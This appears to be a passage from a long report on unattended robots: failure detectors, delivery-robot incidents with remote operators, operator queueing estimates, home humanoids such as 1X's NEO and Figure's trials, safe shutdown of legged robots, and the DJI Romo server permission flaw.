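The consistency check didn't do as well when Liu and colleagues ran it on π₀. It detected 94% of failures, but its balanced accuracy was only 57.8%. The share of successful runs without a false alarm was therefore:

2 × 57.8% − 94% = 21.6%

In other words, it gave false alarms on 78% of successful runs. This shows that a false alarm rate from one robot may not hold for another. It doesn't disprove Agia's results, because the teams used different policies and tasks and set their thresholds differently.

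ReAP also did worse on new tasks. The team trained it on seven of ten simulated tasks and tested it on the other three. Its balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 77% in the main test, though it still had the best average of the methods compared. The team set the thresholds using recordings of successful runs of the new tasks, which an owner who asks for something new would not have. The owner would have to watch the robot succeed many times before leaving it alone.

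Sentinel's progress check also depends on the internet because it runs on a remote service. If the home's connection drops, a policy running on the robot can continue with only the consistency check, which detects 44% of steady failures. The robot should treat the loss of its monitor as a fault and finish or pause the task safely, as it would after a missing heartbeat.

Even a correct alarm may not help. CheckVLA examined 140 remaining failures. In 23.6% of them, the situation was already physically beyond repair, and in 14.3%, the robot had misunderstood the task or planned the wrong action, which a timely alarm couldn't correct. Another 31.4% involved an alarm that came too late or not at all. In a laboratory, someone can pick up a dropped object and start the next trial, but in an empty kitchen a broken jar stays on the floor, and the robot has to avoid driving through it.

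### Harm from a task that succeeds

Suppose an owner asks a robot to clear the table, and it finishes on time but throws everything in the bin, including the tablets that were lying there. RoboMonitor would probably report a completed task, because *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* counts a run as failed only if the robot never reaches the last phase, and this robot reaches it.

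ReAP's training could teach the detector to treat damage as safe. Every frame of a successful run gets a target risk of zero, even if the robot knocks over a vase while completing the task. Teams could avoid this by labelling damage separately from task success, but someone would then have to check every run for damage.

The Verona detector doesn't depend on success, and could react if the robot moved at an unusual speed or took an unusual route. It wouldn't react to the robot throwing away the tablets, because carrying them to the bin looks like carrying rubbish. Sentinel's consistency check wouldn't react either if the policy's plans stayed the same throughout.

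Physical harm is easier to measure than task failure. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) separates evidence that a robot can detect and repair failures from measurements of contact, such as force and pressure. A force limit can stop an arm that presses too hard on a person's hand, even if the arm is folding laundry correctly.

A designer could write a rule that the robot must never put medicine in the bin, but the rule would work only if the robot recognised the packet of tablets on camera. The robot could also put anything it doesn't recognise in a tray for the owner to check. This would make the robot slower and less useful, but the owner could get the tablets back.

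## Delivery robots supervised by remote operators

Delivery robots carry food and parcels along pavements and across roads, usually far from any employee. Software on the robot steers, brakes and avoids obstacles, and a remote team handles whatever the software can't. Companies pay this team to answer alarms that an absent owner would soon ignore, but they differ in how closely the team watches the robots.

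Starship Technologies, an Estonian company, mostly provides help on demand. In ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, its head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, says the robots generally drive themselves. Sometimes, for safety or because of a specific incident, a robot connects to an office team, which assesses the situation and can take control. Nobody watches the robots constantly, and Aaviksoo says that doing so with several thousand of them is neither physically possible nor economically sustainable. According to the Estonian version, ERR's *Starship plaanib pakirobotite ohutuse parandamiseks tarkvaramuudatusi*, no robot has a person assigned only to it.

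Enterprise Estonia's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* reports that Starship has 2,700 robots and plans to have 12,000 by 2027. If all 2,700 were out at once, assigning one operator to each robot would require 2,700 operators per shift. At an illustrative 30 robots per operator, 90 would be enough.

Coco Robotics, which delivers for Uber Eats and DoorDash in several US cities, says that "human safety pilots" monitor its robots in real time. That could mean one person watching one camera feed, or one person waiting for alerts from dozens of robots. In their statements on the incidents below, none of the companies says how many robots each operator monitors.

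### Fifteen minutes on a railway crossing

On the evening of 15 January 2026, a Coco robot stopped on a railway crossing in Miami, and a passenger train destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. Guillermo Dapelo, who was walking his dogs, filmed the collision. According to Fox Business' *SEE IT*, he estimated that the robot had been there for roughly 15 minutes. He also said that an Uber Eats courier had reported the robot's location to Coco minutes before the train came.

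In a statement, Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations, blamed a "rare hardware failure" during the crossing and said that people monitor the robots in real time. If so, someone at Coco should have known about the problem long before the courier did. Hansen did not say whether that person could have done anything about it.

If the motors had failed but the cameras and radio still worked, an operator would have seen that the robot had stopped on the rails but could not have made it move. The operator could have called the railway or sent a field worker, who might have been half an hour away. Asking a passer-by to drag the robot clear would have put that person in front of a train.

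Calling the railway was probably the best option. The Straits Times' *Uber Eats delivery robot stuck on track loses high-speed stand-off with train* cites experts who say that a train at speed may need more than 1 km to stop, even with emergency braking. At an illustrative 100 km/h, a train covers 1 km in 36 seconds, so the driver needs the warning at least 36 seconds before reaching the crossing. If the operator takes 1 minute to notice the problem and 2 minutes to reach the railway's control room, and the controller takes 2 more to reach the driver, the warning arrives after 5 minutes. In Miami, that would have left about 10 minutes to spare.

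Neither outlet reports whether Coco called the railway or when its staff first learned that the robot had stopped. They may have noticed within seconds but had no way to move it, in which case Coco needs an emergency contact at the railway and perhaps a second means of moving the robot. If they instead learned of it from the courier, Coco needs better monitoring. A log with the times of the last wheel movement, the first alert and the first call would show which happened. Hansen said that Coco was reviewing the incident.

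A heartbeat monitor in the office could have detected even a fault that stopped the robot's radio from transmitting. It could have raised an alarm after a few seconds without a signal and shown the robot's last reported position, which was on a railway line.

Coco pointed out that its robots had worked in Miami for over a year and crossed the same tracks several times a day. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Popular Science quotes Hansen giving a top speed of about 5 mph, or 2.2 m/s, at which a 10 m crossing takes 4.5 seconds. Four crossings a day for a year would add up to:

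4 × 365 × 4.5 s = 6,570 s, or about 1.8 hours on the tracks.

A hardware fault that occurs once in a thousand hours of driving would very likely not have shown up in that time. Its consequences also depend on where it happens. Most robots stop when something breaks, which is reasonable on a pavement but dangerous on a railway. The robot needs to check its motors, battery and connection before it enters such a place, and the route planner should prefer a bridge or detour if there is one.

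### An operator who saw the same glass

In March 2026, two delivery robots in Chicago drove through the glass of bus shelters within 48 hours of each other. The first, a Serve Robotics robot, crashed in West Town at about 4 p.m. on the 22nd, according to *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), an article on the website of the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics lab. Popular Science dates the crash to the 23rd. The second, a Coco robot, crashed at about 8:30 a.m. on the 24th. Neither crash injured anyone.

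Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had failed at the same moment. He compared the sensors to layers of Swiss cheese, because one usually catches what another misses. If each of three sensors misses an obstacle on 1% of approaches, independently of the others, all three miss it on one approach in a million. But if none of the three can detect clean glass in dull light, and the robot meets such glass on one approach in a thousand, it will miss an obstacle about once in a thousand approaches, and adding similar sensors will not reduce that rate.

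Hansen said that the dull weather had made the glass hard for the Coco robot's sensors to detect, and that a remote operator had decided to steer around one of the shelter's posts and through the shelter. He attributed the incident to both environmental conditions and operator judgment, and said that no sensor had malfunctioned. The operator had taken control, so this was not a case of an unanswered alert.

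The operator had only the robot's view of the shelter, but a person who recognises a bus shelter can infer that there is probably glass between the posts even when none is visible.

Coco told its operators never to drive through a bus shelter, whatever they think they can see, and gave them more training. Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near shelters. The software change reaches every robot at once and doesn't depend on an operator's memory, but it works only if the robot registers a nearby shelter. Slowing down also limits the damage when detection fails, because halving the speed cuts the impact energy to a quarter. Coco could also have its software block any command to drive through a shelter's mapped outline.

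Neither change gives the robots a new way to detect glass. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student at the Pennsylvania laboratory, is working on an ultrasonic sensor that would. Sound bounces off a clean pane, so the echo reveals an obstacle even when the cameras show an open path.

Coco said that this was its first incident "of this kind" in more than a million miles of deliveries. That wording excludes the Miami collision two months earlier.

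### A red light in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October 2026, a bus in central Tallinn, Estonia, hit a Starship robot delivering for Bolt and pushed it along the road. The robot had entered a pedestrian crossing at the junction of Luise and Tehnika streets. The collision made international news in November. ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* reports that, according to the city's transport company, TLT, the robot crossed on red, the bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. TLT put the number of injured at "up to nine".

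Nobody on the bus asked for an ambulance, and the driver and the control centre agreed that the bus should continue its route. TLT later received a health complaint from a passenger and filed a police report. Many headlines therefore overstated the certainty when they reported as fact that nine people were injured.

El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports Starship's explanation. Aaviksoo said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system. The pedestrian and vehicle signals also lined up from the robot's position, which made them harder to tell apart. He added that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly, and that the robot may have crossed partly because no vehicles were approaching.

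This looks like an unrecognised failure, and according to Starship, the robot contacted remote staff only after the collision. Traffic lights that broadcast their current state by radio would provide an independent check.

In Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026), a German news agency report, Aaviksoo defends the robots by saying they had already crossed this junction successfully more than 4,000 times. If "successfully" means without a collision, the figure could include other crossings on red when no bus was coming. To find out, Starship would have to compare its robots' crossing times with the traffic light records.

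Accounts of what happened next differ. A TLT board member said that the robot "fled". Aaviksoo told ERR News that the robot contacted the office, whose staff were responsible for moving it off the road, and that it waited at the kerb. It stayed at the scene for about 10 minutes. Both accounts could be true, since the robot may have waited 10 minutes and still left before the police came. El Cronista reverses Starship's order of events, saying that the robot contacted the support team only after those 10 minutes, which could mean that it stood in rush-hour traffic in the meantime. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, notes that Starship based its account on telemetry, so publishing the time stamps would resolve the question.

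Starship contacted the police and opened an internal investigation. The Machine Record classes the case as established by press reporting and links no regulator or court documents to it, so the explanation of the missed red light still comes from the company.

Direct control by a person might not have prevented the crash. In another Tallinn case in 2026, the remote driver of a taxi stopped at a red light, then drove on and crashed, according to the police account in bne IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas*. The taxi company blamed human error and said its systems had worked normally.

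### How long a robot waits for an operator

Where robots do call for help, the delay depends mainly on how busy the operators are. The following figures are illustrative. One operator serves a fleet, each request takes 3 minutes on average, and each robot needs help every 2 hours. With N robots, the operator is busy for this share of the time:

ρ = N × 3 / 120 = N / 40

If requests arrive at random and the operator answers them in order, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator starts on a request:

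average wait = 3 min × ρ / (1 − ρ)

The formula also assumes that the length of a request varies a lot, with many short ones and a few long ones.

| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 3 min | 4% |
| 30 | 75% | 9 min | 21% |
| 36 | 90% | 27 min | 55% |

Increasing the number of robots from 20 to 36 adds 80% to the operator's work but makes the average wait nine times as long. Paying for an operator who is idle half the time is useful because the idle time allows quick answers. At 40 robots, the operator would have no idle time, and the formula gives a queue that grows without limit.

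The formula overestimates waits for larger fleets because it assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however many robots are already waiting, when in fact a waiting robot makes no new requests. If each robot needs help once per 2 hours of driving, the average waits fall to 2.3, 5.4 and 9.0 minutes. Robots in the 36-robot fleet still wait almost four times as long as those in the 20-robot fleet, and at any moment about three of the 36 are stopped, either waiting for help or receiving it.

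Sharing operators reduces the wait. By the first method, the average wait is about 8 minutes when three operators jointly serve 108 robots, compared with 27 when each serves 36 alone. The operators are just as busy, but a robot never waits for one of them while another is free.

It is optimistic to assume that robots call for help at random times, because bad weather affects a whole fleet at once. Popular Science describes videos of one delivery robot in flood water and another spinning its wheels in snow. If 20 robots call one operator at the same moment and each call takes three minutes, the last robot waits 57 minutes.

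An urgent request, such as one from a robot on a railway line, should go to the front of the queue. If such requests are rare, the robot waits only for the operator to finish the current request, which takes 2.7 minutes on average even with 36 robots. An operator who can interrupt the current request can respond almost at once. The software has to recognise which requests are urgent, for example by comparing the robot's position with a map of railway crossings.

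The calculation also shows why companies don't have a person confirm every road crossing, even though doing so might have helped in Tallinn. If a robot crosses ten roads an hour and each confirmation takes 30 seconds, it uses 5 minutes of an operator's time per hour. Twelve robots would take up the whole hour, leaving the operator no time to deal with problems. A company could require confirmation only at junctions it knows to be difficult, but Starship's 4,000 crossings of the Tallinn junction before the collision would have led it to class that junction as easy.

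### A police perimeter that was not on the map

In June 2026, a DoorDash robot in Chandler, Arizona, entered a perimeter that a police tactical team had set up around a weapons-related incident (Moritz, *DoorDash Food Delivery Robot Refuses to Leave SWAT Scene*). The robot, called Dot, uses roads and cycle lanes and can reach 20 mph. Officers repeatedly ordered it to leave, but it didn't respond. They set off a stun grenade while it was there. Eventually they contacted DoorDash, and a technician loaded the robot onto a truck.

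DoorDash said the robot had "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting safely. That may well be true, but stopping was the wrong response because the police wanted the robot to leave. The street had been part of its authorised area until the police closed it, so a monitor that compared the robot's position with the stored map would not have detected a problem, however accurate the position was.

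Companies can already remove places from their maps after an incident. According to *Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП* (2026), a Russian-language report, Starship removed the Tallinn junction from its delivery routes while it investigated. In Chicago, city council member Daniel La Spata temporarily banned both companies' robots from his ward. Changes like these can wait for a routine map update, but a police perimeter may appear within minutes and be gone by evening.

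A temporary exclusion area for such an event needs several steps:

1. The police, the fire service or a road crew tell the company which streets to avoid. For this they need a number that someone answers at once, or a shared system for entering closures.

2. The company's staff draw the area as a polygon and give it an expiry time, so that the street doesn't stay closed to robots for months because nobody remembered to reopen it.

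3. The server sends the area to every robot nearby, and each robot confirms that it has received it. An operator takes over any robot that doesn't confirm.

4. Robots outside the area plan a new route. For a robot already inside, an operator asks the officers whether it should leave, and by which street, or stay where it is.

The server has to send a boundary change immediately. If a robot checked for map updates only every 5 minutes, it could travel up to 2.7 km at 20 mph (8.9 m/s) before it received the new boundary, or almost 700 m at pavement speed.

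The slowest step is likely to be the first, contacting the delivery company. Officers have more urgent things to do during an armed operation than look up the company, and a city may have several. Moritz suggests that the team may not have known how to shut the robot down safely. A phone number and a clearly marked stop button on the robot would help, but an officer would have to approach it to press the button. An operator who watches the cameras could notice police vehicles and act before anyone calls, but an operator who waits for alerts might not notice them in time.

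### What the rules require of operators

A rule that requires remote monitoring could be strict or lax, depending on how it defines "monitoring". If it means watching the camera feed, one person can cover a few robots at most. If a screen that displays alerts is enough, one person could cover 36 robots and comply even if a robot in trouble waits 27 minutes for a response. A limit on response time would be easier to check, because the company's logs would show when each request arrived and when someone answered it.

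About 100 delivery robots from Serve and Coco operate in Chicago under a pilot programme that the City Council approved in 2022. The programme ends in May 2027 unless the council acts. In December, before the bus-shelter crashes, the city added a category for reporting problems with the robots to 311, its non-emergency service line. These reports can reveal incidents that a company might not notice or mention. Residents can describe broken glass and a robot driving away, but they cannot tell whether an operator was in control, which was the most important fact in Coco's case.

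In Estonia, a delivery robot's operator or user must make sure after a crash that the robot stops and poses no further danger, Maria Pashkevich of the country's Transport Administration told ERR News. If someone has been injured or killed and the operator can tell, for example through a camera, the operator or user must notify the emergency centre and follow its instructions.

In Tallinn, the passengers who fell were inside the bus, where the robot's camera would have had trouble showing them. Aaviksoo said the situation had seemed clear because the bus drove off and Starship detected no police or rescue vehicles. But the bus left because its driver and control centre thought nobody needed help, and nobody had called the emergency services. Each side could take the other's departure or silence as a sign that all was well. A rule requiring the operator to report every collision with an occupied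 vehicle would apply whatever the camera showed.

Pashkevich also said that the administration's accident database contained no crash involving a delivery robot in which a person was hurt, but she added that people may not report such incidents to the police.

Some incidents become public only because someone requests the records. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* relies on a police report that the outlet obtained through a public records request. According to that report, a Starship robot at Arizona State University abruptly changed direction and knocked over a university employee. It began to drive away, then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground. A Starship employee asked the police for her contact details to offer her insurance information and promotional codes. An investigator would need Starship's own log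 to find out why the robot reversed and whether an operator was connected at the time.

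## Humanoid robots in homes with part-time remote helpers

Delivery companies keep remote staff on duty while their robots are out, but in the best-documented arrangement for household humanoids, owners have to book remote help and the robot works alone the rest of the time. 1X sells this arrangement with NEO, a 30 kg, 168 cm humanoid. On its order page, *NEO*, 1X offers early owners "basic autonomy", plus an expert who can supervise the robot remotely at scheduled times when it faces a chore it doesn't know. Market Business News gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month, with US deliveries due to start in 2026 and other countries to follow from 2027.

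### Who can connect to NEO

According to smartmania.cz's Czech account of the sessions, *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the remote expert is a 1X employee in the United States. The owner books a time and must then admit the expert by voice or phone. The expert sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and steers the robot with a virtual reality headset. Owners can also operate the robot this way from anywhere with their own headset. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that owners also choose which difficult tasks the experts may perform.

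Light rings on the sides of NEO's head change colour while a remote expert is connected. People in the room can see them, but an owner who approved the session while at work can't use them to check whether it has ended. The app lets owners schedule chores and monitor the robot, but the order page doesn't mention a record of past sessions.

1X says it can blur people in the picture, but smartmania.cz points out that this doesn't hide letters on the table. Owners can also exclude rooms, though accounts differ on what this does. smartmania.cz says the robot never enters an excluded room, so it can't clean an excluded bathroom by itself either. Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) describes the zones as places where the operator cannot send the robot. If the exclusion applies only to operators, NEO could still carry its cameras into an excluded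 bedroom between sessions. In either case, the software has to identify which room the robot is in, and a robot vacuum's virtual walls fail when its software can't do this.

TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes an online commenter who fears that police with a warrant could have an operator search an owner's wallet while the owner is out. The approval step is supposed to prevent uninvited sessions, but it protects the owner only if 1X's systems enforce it. The same is true of any safeguard against outsiders who try to access the cameras.

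### Tau's hired cleaners

CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) describes a San Francisco pilot, open to 1,000 households, in which Tau Robotics rents out a humanoid for $30 an hour to vacuum, wipe kitchen counters and take out the rubbish. Tau trains the robots using artificial intelligence, but that doesn't tell us whether anyone watches them during a visit. If a remote operator stays connected throughout and the robot leaves when the visit ends, it is never in the home without an operator. If no operator stays connected and the customer goes out, the robot works unattended.

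Each robot costs $50,000 to make. If we assume for illustration that it lasts for 5,000 hours of cleaning, the machine costs $10 an hour, which leaves $20 of the $30 hourly price for transport, repairs and any remote staff. Paying one operator per robot would be hard, so Tau would have a strong reason to give each operator several robots. A customer who plans to go out during the cleaning should ask whether an operator will be watching, how many other robots that person is covering, and who would come if the robot broke down.

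### How well humanoids work without help

At one of NEO's first press demonstrations, the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. According to smartmania.cz, a person controlled all of these movements. The demonstration therefore shows that NEO's body is slow and can lose its balance even with expert help, but it shows little else about what the robot can do alone.

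Figure, a Californian competitor, has published better evidence about its own robots. In September 2026 it reported trials of Helix 2.5, a neural network that controls its Figure 03 humanoid, in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots completed 56% of whole tasks, against 9% for a comparison model. Figure designed and ran the trials itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently peer-reviewed the results.

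The design was fairly strict. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) gives the rules for each task:

- Tidying the living room meant putting 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy.
- A folded towel had to have its four corners within an inch of each other, after at most three minutes.
- For a made bed, the pillows and both corners of the duvet had to reach the top third, with the fabric smooth. The robot had a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

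Figure set the scoring rules beforehand and gave no credit for partly finished tasks. A trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The robots had trained on all three tasks, but in other places and with other toys, towels and bedding. For each task, Figure used the same version of the network in all 30 homes.

Both models had the same design and task training. The only difference was that Helix 2.5 had first learned from Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people's everyday activities, while the comparison model started from random values. Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* adds that Figure reset each scene identically for both models. Scorers worked blind. The gap between 9% and 56% is therefore good evidence that learning from recordings of people helps, even though Figure ran the comparison. It doesn't show that 56% is high enough to leave a robot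 alone, and Figure says that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, gives the count as 237 of 420 attempts, and puts the comparison model at 8.3%. If the 420 attempts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way. But there were 14 attempts per home on average, and a home with an awkward bed or a dark sofa could spoil several of them. With an illustrative correlation of 0.2 between attempts in the same home, the margin becomes:

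1.96 × √(0.564 × 0.436 / 420 × (1 + 13 × 0.2)) = 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

All-or-nothing scoring makes the robot look clumsier than it is. If it tidied all 14 toys in 56% of attempts, and each toy was an independent risk, it would handle a single toy correctly 96% of the time. But the whole-task rate still matters to an owner. At 56%, someone who left the robot three such chores a day would find all three finished on about 18% of days.

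For an empty home, how the other 183 attempts failed matters more than the percentage, because a robot that somebody had to catch is a more serious failure than a harmless half-folded towel. Infobae and Wallstreetcn don't separate the attempts that ran out of time from those in which a person intervened. Epoch AI, a research organisation, includes failure modes as well as success rates in its assessment of household robots. The possibility of an intervention also means that people were ready to step in during Figure's trials, which therefore tested autonomy but not unattended operation.

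### The 12% figure from Stanford

*Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives a much lower figure, saying that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks" such as folding clothes or washing dishes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) traces this figure to the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated homes, in which the best team completed 12.4% of tasks in full and scored about 26% with partial credit. The tasks are "real" in the sense that researchers chose them by surveying people about the housework they wanted robots to do.

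The rise from 12% to 56% does not measure a year's progress, because Figure chose three tasks for one robot and trained it on each, while the competition used a different robot, different tasks and different scoring rules. Simulated objects also behave differently from real towels.

The Stanford report describes a benchmark that measures whether a robot does its work safely, which neither of these percentages does. The benchmark, ResponsibleRobotBench, has 23 multi-stage tasks involving electrical, fire, chemical and human-related hazards. A task counts only if the robot finishes it and meets the safety conditions, which can include asking a person for help. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored highest at 64%. The scoring rule would still suit a home robot much better than a count of folded towels.

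### Between the sessions

NEO "works autonomously by default", according to 1X's website (quoted in The NESS, 2025). Owners can schedule its chores, and it plugs itself in when it needs power. A full battery lasts 4 hours and, at the advertised 6 minutes of charging per hour of use, would take 24 minutes to recharge. The robot could therefore be active for most of a working day with nobody at home.

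Owners book an expert only for tasks that look difficult, so no one is watching when the robot does a routine chore. The robot can still fail at these chores. Figure's robots failed in 44% of attempts at tasks they had been trained for.

Suppose an owner is out from 9 to 5 and has booked an expert from 2 to 3. A fault that strikes at a random moment has a 7 in 8 chance of falling outside the session. A fault before 2 o'clock waits 2.5 hours on average for the expert, and one after 3 waits an hour on average for the owner. If the robot sends no alert, the average delay over the whole day is:

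(5 × 2.5 h + 1 × 0 h + 2 × 1 h) / 8 = 1.8 h

In that time, a tap running at 6 litres a minute would release about 650 litres. Moving the session to midday would shorten the average delay a little, while a working alert could cut it to minutes. The order page doesn't say whether NEO alerts anyone when a chore fails, or what it does next if nobody is connected. The detectors described earlier could send such alerts, but the owner would also receive their false alarms and have no operator on call to check them.

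### When the connection drops

If the connection fails while NEO is working alone, no one can monitor it remotely, but it can keep moving, provided the software that controls it runs on board. If the connection fails during a session with a remote helper, the robot also loses the person who was deciding what to do, so it needs a rule for how long to keep following the last command. Waiting half a second before reacting would avoid stopping for every brief Wi-Fi dropout, but at NEO's walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the robot would travel 0.7 m in that time. NEO also has 5G, so it could in principle switch connections before it has to stop.

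A humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 apparently had no such rule, or one that failed. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) says its remote connection reportedly broke during a demonstration, and it then fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs. Engineers tried to hold it down and seemed unable to switch it off immediately. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) also attributes the behaviour to a communication failure. Both accounts rely on a social media video, which can show the fall and the thrashing but not whether the connection failed.

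If the connection was the cause, the robot's balance or its response to a fault depended on an outside signal, which is a poor design for any machine that can fall over. The thrashing might have come from balance software still issuing commands meant for a standing robot, though the video can't confirm this either. Several engineers were within reach in Beijing, but in an empty home the thrashing could have continued until the battery ran out or something broke.

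A standing humanoid would often fall over if it locked its joints or cut its power as soon as it lost the control signal. *Sự cố robot hình người mất kiểm soát quẫy đạp liên tục* (2026), an article in the Vietnamese regional newspaper Báo Lâm Đồng, says that robots should do one or the other, which is sensible for an arm bolted to a bench or a lawn mower on level ground.

### Why a legged robot cannot just switch off

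A standing humanoid uses its motors to stay upright. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a neural network that keeps the whole body stable while it moves, trained on over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement and in simulation. Without power, that control stops and the joints may give way. The joints of 1X's NEO probably would, because 1X rates them at 95% "backdrivability", meaning an outside force such as the robot's own weight can turn them easily.

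Locking the joints keeps the legs stiff but doesn't remove the robot's forward motion. Engineers often treat a walking robot as an upside-down pendulum. To come to rest, it has to put a foot this far ahead of its centre of mass:

distance = v × √(h / g)

In this formula, v is the walking speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is gravitational acceleration. For NEO walking at 1.4 m/s, with an assumed h of 0.9 m, the distance is 0.42 m. If the joints lock while the toes are only 15 cm ahead of the centre of mass, the robot tips forward. By the same formula, locking the joints would keep the robot upright only below about 0.5 m/s, and only with the feet flat on the floor.

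If a rigid pole as tall as NEO fell over, its top would hit the floor at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). A limp robot would crumple and land more slowly, but at 30 kg it could still hurt a child or a pet. The robot could also damage itself. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, reports that a different robot, in China, hit a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw off a shower of sparks. In an empty home with a carpet, sparks could start a fire with nobody there to put it out.

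To stop safely, a humanoid therefore has to slow down over a step or two, put down what it is carrying, and sit or kneel somewhere clear of stairs and doorways before it can cut the power. These movements need working motors, a charged battery and onboard balance software, so the robot should start them well before the battery is empty. If NEO waited half a second for the connection before starting to stop, it would need at least another 0.42 m to stop walking, or about 1.1 m in total.

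Once the robot has fallen, cutting the power becomes the right response. A tilt sensor can detect that the body is lying flat, and a separate circuit could then disconnect the motors without waiting for the main software. This approach would have been appropriate for the robot in Beijing. The circuit would need to distinguish a fall from a deliberate movement, since a robot cleaning under a sofa may also be nearly horizontal.

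### Safeguards for an empty home

Factories can reduce the risk by changing the robot's surroundings. When BMW tested a Figure robot at its South Carolina plant, it added barriers and partitions and improved the 5G coverage, according to Market Business News. Most homes won't get these changes, so the safeguards have to come from the robot and its operators.

| Safeguard | What it needs in an empty home | What 1X describes for NEO |
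|---|---|---|
| Physical off switch | Someone to press it | The order page mentions none |
| Task limits | Correct recognition of objects and rooms | Nothing very heavy, hot or sharp; no cooking at first |
| Remote session on alarm | A detected fault, a connection and a free operator | Sessions that the owner schedules |

An off switch would help when the owner is at home, but it should make the robot step and sit down before shutting down, unless the robot is already on the floor. A second button could cut the power immediately in case someone's hand is trapped.

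Task limits are the most useful of the three when nobody is home, because they prevent some accidents without requiring anyone to respond. NEO's limits apply all the time. An owner could add stricter ones for an empty home, such as no running water and no stairs, and still let the robot fold laundry, which it can safely leave half finished. The robot would need to detect whether anyone is home. The location of the owner's phone would be misleading if the owner went out and a child stayed home.

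Starting a remote session whenever an alarm goes off would cover much of the time between bookings. In the earlier queueing example, an operator who was busy half the time handled 10 three-minute requests an hour, or 80 in eight hours, with an average wait of 3 minutes. A robot that attempted five chores a day and failed at 44% of them would make 2.2 requests a day, so one operator could serve about 36 robots. Finishing a half-made bed would take longer than 3 minutes, which would considerably reduce the number of robots an operator could serve.

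Such a session also conflicts with NEO's approval rule. If the operator has to wait for the owner to answer the phone, help may arrive an hour late. If the owner approves all emergency sessions in advance, a false alarm lets a stranger look around an empty home. A reasonable compromise would be to approve sessions in advance only for specific alarms, such as a fall or running water, and limit the operator to stopping the robot and making the room safe. The owner should get a recording of each session.

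Neither 1X's order page nor the press accounts of NEO give test results for any of the three safeguards. The order page lists a score below 250 on the head injury criterion, a measure from car crash tests. For a constant acceleration of a (in g) lasting T seconds, the score is T × a^2.5, so 250 corresponds to about 49 g for 15 milliseconds. The US limit for cars over 15 milliseconds is 700. But 1X doesn't say on the page who measured the score, or whether it applies to a swinging arm or to the whole robot falling on someone.

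1X could start by cutting the connection at random moments while NEO walks, climbs stairs and carries things, and publishing how often it falls. If NEO did not fall in 100 of these tests, 1X could say with 95% confidence only that it falls in fewer than about 3% of such disconnections.

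## The DJI Romo vacuum and the exposure of robot camera feeds

In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, found that he could track thousands of robot vacuums in other people's homes without the owners' permission. He had bought a Romo, the first vacuum from the drone maker DJI, and wanted to steer it with a PlayStation controller. Using an AI coding assistant, he worked out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers and wrote his own control program. When the program connected, it received data from nearly 7,000 Romos in 24 countries.

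The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* describes a live demonstration on 10 February. In nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop listed 6,700 devices and collected over 100,000 messages. Each robot sent a message every three seconds giving its serial number, the rooms it was cleaning, the distance it had covered and the obstacles it had met. When the reporter gave Azdoufal the serial number of a colleague's Romo in another country, he could tell that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and within minutes he had an accurate floor plan of the home.

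The evidence for video access is weaker. Fortune (2026) reports that Azdoufal could tap into live camera feeds and switch on microphones in strangers' homes. He told The Verge that he had tested this with a friend, but DJI had blocked this access by the day of the demonstration, and he couldn't view video from the colleague's robot. He did show live video from his own Romo without entering its PIN. DJI accepts that the flaw made unauthorised viewing possible but calls the possibility "theoretical".

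### What the server failed to check

A program that requests a robot's data has to send a token, a digital key that identifies the user. The server should then check that the token is genuine and that the user has permission to see that robot. DJI's server didn't properly check permission, so a genuine token for one vacuum gave access to the others.

The Verge wrote that the data was visible in cleartext, and DJI replied that the connection between robot and server had always been encrypted. Kumari explains in *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* that the encryption worked but the server didn't restrict access. Both companies' statements can be true, since encryption kept outsiders from reading messages on their way to the server, but the server then passed them to Azdoufal as an accepted user.

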